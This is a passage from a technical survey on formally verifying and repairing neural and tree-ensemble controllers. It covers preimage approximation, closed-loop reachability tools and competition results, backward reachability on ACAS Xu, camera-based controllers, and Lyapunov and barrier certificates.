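| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1%, exact count | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6%, sampling | 61 s |
| ACAS Xu, network 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.25%, sampling | 27 s |

The boxes cover slightly less than the true safe set because the method leaves out small boxes that contain both kinds of input.

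An allowance of 0.5% is large when violations are rare. If 0.01% of the domain were unsafe, the first 3,500 samples would all be safe about 70% of the time, and ε-ProVe would then label the whole domain safe. This label was correct for two networks in the experiments, but Marzari and colleagues needed a formal verifier to confirm it.

### Filling or enclosing the unsafe set

Polytopes, unlike boxes, can follow a sloping boundary. The unsafe inputs are the preimage of the forbidden outputs, meaning the set of all inputs that lead to them. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) introduced a way to fill a preimage with polytopes. PREMAP, the later version by Zhang and colleagues, can also enclose it.

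Both use the linear bounds from the previous section. In the two-neuron network, y is always at least 2·x1, so every input with x1 above 0.5 gives a y above 1 and is unsafe. These inputs form a single polygon that fills 80% of the unsafe set. Splitting on neuron 1 gives two polygons that fill 90%, and then splitting on neuron 2 gives the three exact polygons.

PREMAP instead uses an upper bound to enclose the unsafe set. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 is above 1 almost everywhere, so the first enclosure is nearly the whole square, but splitting shrinks it.

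Every input in the filling is provably unsafe, and every unsafe input is provably in the enclosure. Random samples are used only to guide the splitting and to estimate how much of the unsafe set the polytopes cover.

Zhang and colleagues mapped the inputs for which networks choose a particular action or answer. The percentages are the volume of the polytopes relative to that of the true set of these inputs.

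| Network | Filling | Time | Enclosure | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking, 20 hidden neurons | 4 polytopes, 94.5% | 1.1 s | 4 polytopes, 108.1% | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 15 polytopes, 90.8% | 10.8 s | 1 polytope, 104.1% | 1.0 s |
| Cart-pole, 128 hidden neurons | 66 polytopes, 75.5% | 31 s | 22 polytopes, 124.6% | 11 s |
| Lunar lander, 128 hidden neurons | 97 polytopes, 75.1% | 76 s | 90 polytopes, 124.9% | 72 s |
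| Dubins rejoin (formation flying), 512 hidden neurons | 677 polytopes, 75.0% | 590 s | 43 polytopes, 124.4% | 42 s |

PREMAP's targets were 90% and 110% on the first two tasks and a looser 75% and 125% on the last three. The exact method took 106 minutes on average for the collision avoidance networks and could not handle networks as large as the ones in those last three tasks.

A filling of the unsafe set proves that the set is at least a certain size. A filling of the safe set can prove a claim such as "at least 90% of inputs lead to an allowed action". An enclosure of the safe set can't prove this, because it may include unsafe inputs. An enclosure of the unsafe set is useful for deciding where to override a policy, because it contains every unsafe input.

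In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) present PREMAP2, which they report is at least ten times as fast as the earlier version on control tasks. It also gives confidence intervals for the volumes and can give more weight to inputs more common in use.

### Large and small violation rates

A yes-or-no verifier would classify both five-input networks in the earlier table as unsafe, although one violates its specification on about a tenth of the domain and the other on more than nine tenths. An engineer choosing between two such networks needs their violation rates. CountingProVe's intervals for ACAS Xu networks 2.1 and 2.7 overlap, so they don't establish which network has the lower rate, but the sampled rate of 0.75% for network 2.1 is well below the lower bound of 2.35% for network 2.7.

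A small violation rate can still be a serious problem if the plant's dynamics move the system into the unsafe set. Suppose the limit on y in the two-neuron network is 1.9, so that only 2.6% of the square is unsafe. Suppose also that at each step the plant adds 0.01·y to x1 and leaves x2 unchanged. If y is positive, x1 rises, which raises y further, until y passes 1.9. Since y is positive inside three of the four triangles, about three quarters of all start states lead to a violation. If the plant subtracted 0.01·y instead, no run that started outside the unsafe set would enter it.

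Weighting inputs by how often they occur, as PREMAP2 allows, can account for this. The weights have to come from runs of the policy, and they may change when an engineer repairs the policy.

### Ways to repair a policy

The simplest repair is to label the unsafe inputs with the correct action, add them to the training data and retrain the network. This may also correct the network's actions on similar inputs, but it guarantees nothing and can change the policy's action on any input.

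Editing the weights under constraints can give a guarantee. Halving both output weights of the two-neuron network keeps y at most 1, but it also changes the output in three of the four triangles, including at many safe inputs. A more precise repair adds one neuron:

h3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1), y = h1 + h2 − h3.

The new neuron subtracts exactly the amount by which y exceeds the limit, so the output changes only at the unsafe inputs.

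A runtime override, also called a shield, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its action when necessary. Here it would replace any y above 1 with 1, which has the same effect as the extra neuron. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe earlier work that uses verification in advance to find the regions where a shield must be active, so that the shield doesn't have to check every state.

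An override must act while a safe action is still available. In the earlier braking example, it must act at 46 m, because braking at 35 m is too late.

### Finding and fixing faults in tree ensembles

Cascioli and colleagues combine testing, repair and verification in a loop:

1. Search for runs that end in failure.
2. Find the faults in those runs, meaning the decisions that led from a safe state to an unsafe one.
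3. Change the ensemble so that it takes a different action in every faulty state found so far.
4. Repeat until the search finds no new faults, then run a verifier. If it finds an unsafe run, return to step 2.

In step 3, a mixed-integer program changes the leaf values as little as possible in total. A state reaches only one leaf in each tree, so few values need to change. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the method adds a tree that separates the conflicting states.

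The three small trees from the earlier section on ensembles show a risk of this method. Their policy coasts at 46 m and 22 m/s because each tree gives one vote for coasting, for a total of 3. Lowering one of those votes from +1 to −2 brings the total to 0, which fixes the fault by making the policy brake. But the same three leaves apply whenever the gap is above 40 m and the speed is at most 25 m/s, the only states in which the policy coasted. The repaired policy therefore always brakes, so the car is safe but cannot make progress.

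Cascioli and colleagues tested the loop on ensembles of 20 trees that imitate neural networks. In the "line" problems, a truck delivers packages along a row of places, and the numbers in brackets give the problem's size.

| Problem | Unsafe start states, before and after | Runs that reach the goal, before and after | Proved safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beluga, 4 jigs | 100%, 0% | 85.0%, 100% | Yes |
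| Follow Car | 22.4%, 0% | 77.6%, 100% | No |
| One-way line (30, 20) | 100%, 1.2% | 0%, 98.8% | No |
| One-way line (30, 20), icy with parking | 99.9%, 21.1% | 46.2%, 46.2% | No |
| Two-way line (15, 10), icy | 100%, 0% | 17.2%, 13.8% | Yes |
| Blocksworld, version CI | 1.1%, 0% | 92.0%, 77.7% | Yes |
| Blocksworld, version CA | 1.3%, 0% | 91.8%, 37.3% | No |

The loop made policies safer on nearly every problem, and a verifier proved six of the final policies safe. In most other cases, verification ran out of time or memory. For those policies, 0% means only that the evaluation found no unsafe start among up to 10,000 tested.

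Repair often made the policies more likely to reach the goal, since a run that fails can't reach it. The paper names Blocksworld as the only exception, but its results table also shows a smaller drop for the two-way icy line. In Blocksworld, the repaired policies began to repeat the same moves in a cycle, which avoids failure but doesn't reach the goal.

A repair can also introduce new faults. The loop keeps every old fault as a constraint, so a fixed fault can't return, but one Blocksworld policy still needed 13 rounds to fix 15 faults. Earlier repairs may have introduced some of these faults, or the search may have missed them at first.

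Changing the leaves also corrected faults that the search had not found. For comparison, Cascioli and colleagues added trees that penalised the wrong action only in the exact states the search had found. On Beluga with 5 jigs instead of 4, adding these trees left every start state unsafe, while changing the leaves led to a policy that a verifier proved safe.

### Finding and fixing faults in networks

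Changing one weight in an ordinary network can alter the action in many unrelated states, which makes small, local repairs harder. ReachECO, the repair method that Kresse and colleagues present, avoids this by using a network that rounds its inputs to a fixed set of levels. The rounding divides the state space into boxes with one action each, like the leaves of a decision tree.

ReachECO follows sets of states through the policy and the plant. If a set might reach an unsafe state, it searches for a different action that keeps the set safe. If none exists, it goes back one step and tries again. A solver then chooses one action for each affected box so that all the repairs work together, and a small added circuit changes the action only in those boxes. ReachECO checks the repaired policy before reporting success.

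The table compares repairs to a cruise controller that must not hit the car ahead. The first four methods used advance knowledge of the states from which a collision is unavoidable.

| Method | Proved safe | Time | Share of policy changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining the same type of network | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining a ReLU network | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
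| Local patches to a ReLU network (REASSURE) | Not checked | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO without this knowledge | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning without it | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

The ReLU network that REASSURE patched was safer before the repair, which partly explains why it needed so few changes. The verifier did not support the patched design, so nobody knows whether the repair removed every violation. Further reinforcement learning left some failures in every policy and in some cases greatly reduced the reward.

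ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. They also tested three controllers for docking a spacecraft, the worst of which stayed safe in only 75.9% of 1,000 simulated runs from the chosen start region. ReachECO changed that controller's action in 3,309 boxes, less than 0.001% of the total, and proved the repaired controller safe in just over an hour. The controller's average reward rose slightly.

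Some of these changes may be unnecessary. A controller that steers a car around two obstacles had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 boxes in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs almost never visited several of those boxes. The changes there may have prevented rare crashes or only removed false alarms caused by the verifier's over-approximation.

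## Proving a neural controller safe for a fixed time

ReachECO can follow a set of states through many decisions because its networks output a single action throughout each box. An ordinary network can output a different action at every point of the set, so a verifier has to enclose the actions as well as the states. Otherwise the method, forward reachability analysis, is the same as for trees. In each control period, the verifier bounds the network's possible actions, encloses every state that the plant can pass through under any of them, and checks whether this enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. It then repeats these steps from the states at the end of the period.

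If none of the enclosures for the first n periods touches the unsafe set, every run is safe for n periods. To prove that every run reaches a goal, a tool can look for a step at which the whole enclosure lies inside the goal. This test may fail even when every run reaches the goal, because runs may pass through it at different times.

### How the enclosure grows

Suppose a policy reads a number x and outputs −0.5·x, which the plant adds to x. The next state is x − 0.5·x = 0.5·x, so the distance from zero halves at each step. Runs that start between −1 and 1 are within about 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

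A verifier that records only ranges computes a much looser bound. For x between −1 and 1, the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier adds the largest action to the largest state and gets 1.5, although no run combines the two, because the action at x = 1 is −0.5. The range grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten steps. If states beyond ±2 are unsafe, the proof fails at the second step, when the range is ±2.25.

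Boxes also lose information when the motion rotates the set, a problem called the wrapping effect. If a plant rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is about 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns the true square is back where it started, but a verifier that draws a new box after each turn has one 16 times as wide as the original square.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured the effect on a simulated rover that must avoid a round obstacle. They used two methods to compute the set of start states from which a collision might be possible. The tool NNV drew a new box at each step, while the other method calculated, for each point on a fine grid, how close the worst run from there comes to the obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid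 method's for runs of half a second and 3.2 times as large for runs of 2.5 seconds.

The grid method was also faster, but the rover has only three state variables. At 100 points per variable, its grid has a million points. A drone with 12 state variables would need 10^24 points, so tools for larger plants have to work with sets of states.

### Keeping the action linked to the state

A verifier can avoid the false growth by writing the action as a formula in x instead of a range. In the example, the formula is −0.5·x, and adding it to x gives exactly 0.5·x. For a real network, the formula is only approximate. If linear bounds show that the action is within 0.05 of −0.5·x, the next state is within 0.05 of 0.5·x. The computed range then shrinks towards ±0.1 instead of growing, though it is still wider than the true range.

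Tools do this with different kinds of sets. Taylor models, the polynomials with an error interval used earlier for trees, can describe the state and the action in terms of the same start state. A zonotope is a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the example, (a, −0.5·a) describes all the pairs of state and action. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of these numbers, so it can represent curves such as (a, a²), which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose in a wider shape.

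Another approach is to encode the network and the plant as one mixed-integer program. Its constraints tie each action to the state from which the network computed it. The program replaces the nonlinear terms in the plant's equations with linear pieces, and uses binary variables to select a piece or indicate whether a neuron is active. Each additional time step adds more of these variables, so the program soon becomes too large to solve.

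Splitting the start set also helps, even for a verifier that uses only ranges. In the example, cutting the interval from −1 to 1 into 29 equal parts keeps every range within ±2 for ten steps. Doing the same for twenty steps would require 1,663 parts. With four variables that all behave this way, ten steps would require 29^4 boxes, or about 700,000. Most tools therefore keep the action linked to the state and split only when the sets are still too wide.

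### Results from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, the contest whose falsification results appeared earlier, also has a category for proofs about neural controllers in a closed loop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 benchmarks:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant.
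- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax uses intervals or polytopes, and assumes that the network updates its action continuously instead of once per control period, which can change a verdict.

The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and no controller takes more than 12 inputs. They are far smaller than the networks that verifiers can check one decision at a time, which can have millions of parameters. The table shows how long some of the proofs took. "Not proved" includes tasks for which a tool's developers reported no result.

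| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| Cart-pole | 227 s, smaller start set | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved | Not proved |
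| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |

In the cruise control task, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools quickly proved that it does.

The quadrotor, a drone with 12 state variables, must climb to a given altitude and stay there. CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 parts, which helps explain why it took about a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a smaller set, one hundredth as wide in each of the six variables that differ between starting states, and so one trillionth of the volume.

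In the docking task, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. No tool has proved this, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the limit. The margin is also very small, since the highest starting speed is about 0.396 m/s and the limit at the closest starting position is about 0.403 m/s. An enclosure only slightly too wide therefore crosses the limit. JuliaReach did prove the property when the range of starting speeds was halved.

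The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the specification covers ten seconds, so a proof must follow 500 decisions. CORA succeeded only with a start set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each of four variables, or about 2.6% of its original volume.

The navigation task compares two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained on whole sets of states to make its actions less sensitive to small differences in the state. CORA completed its proof about 180 times as fast for the second network. CROWN-Reach needed 640 parts for the first network and 25 for the second. In a closed loop too, training for robustness can therefore determine whether a verifier completes a proof or times out.

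The tools usually use simulation to detect that a specification is false. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If a run breaks the specification, CORA repeats it with guaranteed bounds, since an ordinary simulation is only approximate. For a simple model of an aeroplane, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each confirmed a violation within seven seconds.

The benchmarks were the same as in the previous contest, which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The verdicts hardly changed for the four tools that returned. The main improvement was that JuliaReach became faster, reducing the time for one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

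### Branching over the plant and the network together

When a neural network verifier's bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. In a closed loop, the looseness may come from the network or from the plant, and a tool that analyses the two separately can't easily tell which to split. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) presents CLIPPER, which treats both as parts of one calculation.

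CLIPPER bounds each nonlinear term in the plant's equations between two linear functions, as CROWN does for a neuron. It can then pass these bounds backwards through the plant and the network, from the last step to the first. Terms that depend on the same start state can cancel, as x and −0.5·x partly do in the earlier example. CLIPPER first tries a quicker calculation that computes a new box at each step, and uses the backward calculation where the boxes are too wide.

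If the bounds still don't settle the question, CLIPPER can split:

- the set of start states;
- the range of a state variable at some later step;
- the input range of a neuron, for example into "on" and "off".

CLIPPER estimates from the gradient which split would improve the bound most. It can split the states at later steps as well as at the start, which has no equivalent when checking a single decision. For example, it can divide the states at step 15 into two halves and check the rest of the run from each. It needn't know which start states lead to which half, because every run passes through one of them. In two experiments with a fixed number of splits, allowing splits at later steps made the final set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the start set.

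Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 contest. They replaced each plant's continuous motion with jumps, each computed as if the state changed at a constant rate until the next decision. CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12, but four of the specifications are false in this version, and for those problems "solved" means only that the tool finished computing its sets. The table shows the other eight.

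| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 0.5 s | 60 s | 12 s |
| Cart on a spring | 0.7 s | 2 s | 562 s |
| Unicycle | 79 s | 13 s | 3,941 s |
| Attitude control | 3.5 s | Not proved | Not supported |
| Navigation, standard training | 865 s | 265 s | Not supported |
| Navigation, robust training | 106 s | 7.4 s | Not supported |
| Quadrotor | Not proved | Not proved | Not supported |
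| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | Not proved | Not supported |

OvertPoly uses a mixed-integer program, which restricts the types of neuron it supports. CLIPPER has no such restriction and was much faster on all three problems that both could solve. Its advantage over CORA is smaller. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications, while CORA proved five but was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. This is probably because the vehicle's changing heading rotates the set, which CLIPPER reports as a box.

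Because this comparison involves simplified motion, it doesn't show that CLIPPER would beat CORA in the 2026 contest, which uses continuous motion. In that contest, CORA proved both the attitude control and the quadrotor specifications.

The experiments also didn't test neuron splitting, one of CLIPPER's main features, because its estimates always favoured splitting the states on all 12 problems. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were undecided in the first pass. Neuron splits may matter more for larger networks.

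### Working backwards from a collision

Backward reachability starts with the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that could have led to them. In the halving example, a run can reach a state beyond ±2 only from a state beyond ±4, which it can reach only from a state beyond ±8. These sets move further from the start states at each step back, so no run that starts between −1 and 1 ever becomes unsafe.

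*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) applied this approach to the aircraft collision avoidance networks from the earlier section on single decisions. The proofs in that section covered only single pieces of advice, not whether the aircraft stay apart.

The assumptions favour the system. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed. The sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows each piece of advice exactly and at once. A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, and it is unsafe if the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally when there is no vertical separation.

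To avoid computing bounds on the networks, Bak and Tran round the state to the nearest point of a grid, much as ReachECO's networks round their inputs, so running a network once per grid cell is enough. The search has four steps:

1. Divide the unsafe states into small sets, 1,267,200 in the first attempt.
2. For each set and the advice in force, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
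3. Run the networks on the grid cells that these earlier states touch, and keep only the cells where a network gives that advice.
4. Repeat from step 2. If no earlier states remain, the set is safe. If the search reaches a valid start state, it has found a collision in the system with rounding.

The rounding may have caused this collision, so Bak and Tran replay the run without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they use a finer grid and search again.

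The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed that the original networks caused one too. In one run, the protected aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path when the system told it to make a turn that took it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch happened as the intruder's relative angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

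Many of the collisions involved a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore tried to prove safety for a protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. They found another collision just below this range, at 964 feet per second.

The proof applies only to the system with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks.

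Random simulation was much less effective at finding these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and the batches averaged about 17 collisions each. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so most batches had none. In those 150 million runs, the fastest protected aircraft to have a collision was flying at 343 feet per second.

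### Controllers that read camera images

If a policy reads camera images, verifying it requires knowing which images the camera could produce from each state. No equation describes this relationship, so researchers usually join the controller to an image generator, as in the taxiing task described earlier, and follow sets of states through the combined network. The proof again covers only images that the generator can produce.

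Earlier work mostly used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which generate images from the state and several random numbers. The random numbers make the images vary, but they have no physical meaning, so it is unclear what range to check. A narrow range may leave out images that a real camera would take, but a wide one includes unrealistic images and makes the sets of states grow quickly.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the random numbers, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. They train it to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller. To find these parts, they cover small patches of real images and measure how much the action changes. They also penalise the generator when the controller acts differently on a generated image than on the real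 one.

On four control tasks, this generator gave ranges for the specification's score 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN. However, a proof that uses only one image per state doesn't cover changes in light or weather.

Geng and colleagues also improved how a verifier splits the start set. If a part remains undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe starts, they cut it along the estimated boundary between them. If it remains undecided because the bounds are too loose, they cut it along the variable that most changes the controller's actions, which is not always the one with the widest range. With the same time limit on a camera-based cart-pole task, this left 8.2% of the start set undecided, compared with 21.9% when they halved the range of every variable.

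*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but gives it a physical meaning. Its generator takes as input the state and a few numbers that describe conditions such as the lighting, so an engineer can choose a range of conditions and know what the proof covers. The generator was trained on simulated images, so the result still depends on how closely both the simulator and the generator match the real camera.

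They tested their verification method on a car that must stop before it reaches an obstacle. Earlier researchers had divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, with a GAN in place of the camera, and had left 3,868 cells undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. The new method settled all the cells by combining several analyses:

1. It simulates many runs from each cell and marks the whole cell unsafe if any of them fails.
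2. It follows sets of states forwards from the remaining cells, splitting where necessary.
3. If this fails, it bounds several steps at once, which keeps the links between them.
4. Finally, it follows the set forwards to an intermediate step, then works backwards from the crash states to show that no run can connect the two.

A settled cell may be safe or unsafe, so this doesn't mean the controller is safe everywhere. For a version with colour images, which nobody had verified before, the method settled over 80% of the state space using the new generator.

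Image size and detail still limit some methods. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains and verifies controllers together, but needs greyscale images of fairly low resolution.

A verifier does not need an image generator when a vision network estimates the state and a separate controller acts on the estimate. Lin and colleagues measured the error in such a network's estimates on simulated runway images. They then assumed that the error could take any value within chosen limits at any moment, and checked whether a taxiing aircraft could leave the runway within 20 seconds.

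The aircraft was safe from its start state when the limits covered 99.68% of the errors in the test images, but not when they were widened slightly to cover 99.7%. Lin and colleagues found other controller settings that kept it safe at the wider limits.

The 99.68% coverage applies to single images, and each run uses many, so the proof may cover a smaller share of runs. If the errors were independent and the aircraft used one image per second, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain an error outside the limits. Such a run might still be safe, but the proof would not cover it.

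## Proving a neural controller safe for unlimited time

A fixed-time proof does not cover anything after its last step. To cover unlimited time, researchers usually look for a certificate, a function of the state whose properties guarantee something about all future steps. The verifier then only has to check one condition over a region, instead of following runs through it.

A set of states is forward invariant if no run that starts in it ever leaves. For example, suppose the next state is 0.5·x + w, where x is the current state and w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. If x is between −1 and 1, the next state is between −0.6 and 0.6, which is inside the original range. The same argument applies at every later step, so the range from −1 to 1 is forward invariant. The fixpoint test for trees also ends with an invariant set, but it has to follow sets of states forward to find one.

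The result depends on the limit on w. The range from −1 to 1 stays invariant for disturbances up to 0.5, but a disturbance of 0.6 can push the state from 1 to 1.1. A proof for unlimited time requires the limit to hold at every step. If a gust of wind exceeds it once in a million decisions, a controller that makes ten decisions a second will meet such a gust about once a day.

### Lyapunov, barrier and contraction conditions

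| Certificate | Condition on each step | What it proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at a target state and positive elsewhere | V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), with κ above 0 | Runs settle at the target |
| Barrier function h, which is negative at every unsafe state | If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(next x) ≥ 0 | Runs that start with h ≥ 0 stay safe |
| Contraction metric, a way of measuring distance | distance(next x, next y) ≤ ρ·distance(x, y), with ρ below 1 | Runs draw together |

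A Lyapunov function works like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which keeps falling until the pendulum is at rest. If the next state is 0.5·x, then V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so κ = 0.75. In continuous time, the condition is that V falls at a rate of at least κ·V:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κ·V(x),

where f now gives the rate of change of the state and ∇V is the slope of V.

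With a disturbance w, the state can't settle exactly at the target. Li and colleagues use a weaker condition, V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) is at most ν. The set where V is at most ρ is then invariant if ρ is at least ν/κ. In the example, V = |x| gives κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, so the interval from −ρ to ρ is invariant if ρ is at least 0.2.

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check conditions over boxes, but a run can leave a box even if the Lyapunov function V falls everywhere inside it. Li and colleagues therefore certify only the states in the box at which V is below a threshold ρ. For every state x in the box, the verifier must show that either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls as required and the next state is still in the box. All certified states belong to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which runs converge to the target.

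Near the target, V and its decrease are both almost zero, so even slightly loose bounds can make the proof fail. In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. The proof then shows that runs enter this neighbourhood and stay there, but not that they settle exactly at the target.

The braking car has a simple barrier function, h = d − v²/12, where d is the gap and v is the speed. This is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. Braking leaves h unchanged, and coasting for half a second reduces it by v/2. A policy that coasts only when h is at least v/2 therefore never lets h become negative, and the car never hits the obstacle. In continuous time, the condition is

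∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x), wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some positive α. This lets h fall quickly where it is large, but not at all where it is zero.

A control barrier function requires only that some available action satisfies this inequality. It proves that a safe policy exists, but a particular network may still output actions that violate the inequality. An engineer must therefore check the network's actions against the inequality, or override the ones that violate it.

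Contraction is useful when a controller has to follow a planned path. If the plan is itself a possible run, other runs move closer to it. In the example, two runs with the same disturbances halve the distance between them at each step, although neither settles at zero. For most plants, ordinary distance is too crude, because a drone that is off to one side has to tilt and pick up speed before it can return. A contraction metric gives each kind of error a suitable weight, by measuring the distance between nearby states x and y as

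√((x − y)ᵀ · M(x) · (x − y)),

where M(x) is a matrix of weights that can change with the state.

### Learning from counterexamples

Nobody has a general recipe for finding these functions, so researchers often train a neural network to be the certificate, together with the controller. Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between training and checking:

1. Train the controller and the certificate on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the condition fails.
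2. Ask a verifier for a state in the region that violates the condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

Suppose a controller is already in place, and each step changes x1 to 0.5·x1 + x2 and x2 to 0.5·x2. We are searching for a Lyapunov function of the form V = x1² + p·x2², so the only number to learn is p.

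| p | Violating state (x1, x2) | V there | V one step later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 1) | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| 2 | None | | |

The first counterexample rules out every p up to 1.33, and the second rules out every p up to 1.75. With p = 2, V decreases from every state except the target, so the search ends.

The controller was stable even when p = 1 failed. If the researcher had allowed only functions of the form p·(x1² + x2²), no value of p would have worked. Failing to find a certificate therefore doesn't show that a controller is unsafe. The certificate's form may be too simple, the training may have gone badly, or the verifier may have run out of time. For one standard test system, researchers have reported that a common polynomial method finds no barrier function of degree below 6.

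According to Li and colleagues, counterexample-guided training often needs a specially designed starting point, and the networks it produces may be hard to verify even when they satisfy the condition.

### Three ways to check a candidate

Sum-of-squares programming proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. In the example with p = 2, the amount by which V falls in one step is

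0.75·x1² − x1·x2 + 0.5·x2² = 0.75·(x1 − ⅔·x2)² + x2²/6,

which is positive everywhere except at the target. The proof is short and easy to check, but the method generally requires the plant, the controller and the certificate all to be polynomials.

SMT solvers can handle other functions, such as sines and exponentials. One of them, dReal, searches for a violating state to within a small numerical tolerance, but it slows down sharply as networks grow.

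The third approach is bound propagation with branch and bound, as in the earlier proofs about single decisions. The continuous-time conditions also involve the slope of the certificate, so *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the slope of each layer and combines these bounds with linear bounds on the plant's equations. It divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and cuts any undecided piece across its longest edge.

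Tests of the method covered six systems with two to four state variables. All six certificates were valid, and the table lists the proof times.

| Neurons in each layer | Pieces examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
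| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not compared |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not compared |

Bound propagation was over 300 times as fast as dReal on the two problems that both solved, although it had the advantage of running on a graphics processor. Verification times for certificates with two layers of 64 neurons range from under two seconds to 36 minutes, so the system and the shape of its safe set can matter far more than the size of the network.

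These networks are certificates, not controllers. Four of the six systems have no control input. For the other two, a cart-pole and a simple two-dimensional system, the proof shows that a safe action is always available, but the test did not include a neural policy.

### Training on the bounds themselves

A certificate can satisfy its condition everywhere and still be hard to verify. Suppose the condition requires a quantity g to be positive, and the lowest value of g in some box of states is 0.1, but the verifier's lower bound is −0.3. Training on sampled states adds no loss for this box, because g is positive at every sample. Certified training penalises the negative bound, adding 0.3 to the loss, and adjusts the networks until the bound is positive.

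This is possible because the bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so a program can calculate how each weight affects them. If L is the lower bound on g in a box, the loss is the average of max(0, −L) over all the boxes. When the loss reaches zero, g is at least zero in every box. A final verification run then checks the exact condition.

Over a large region, the bounds are too loose for this to work well. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore split difficult boxes into smaller ones during training. The final verification can reuse these smaller boxes, which saves time. They report that for a drone moving in two dimensions, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

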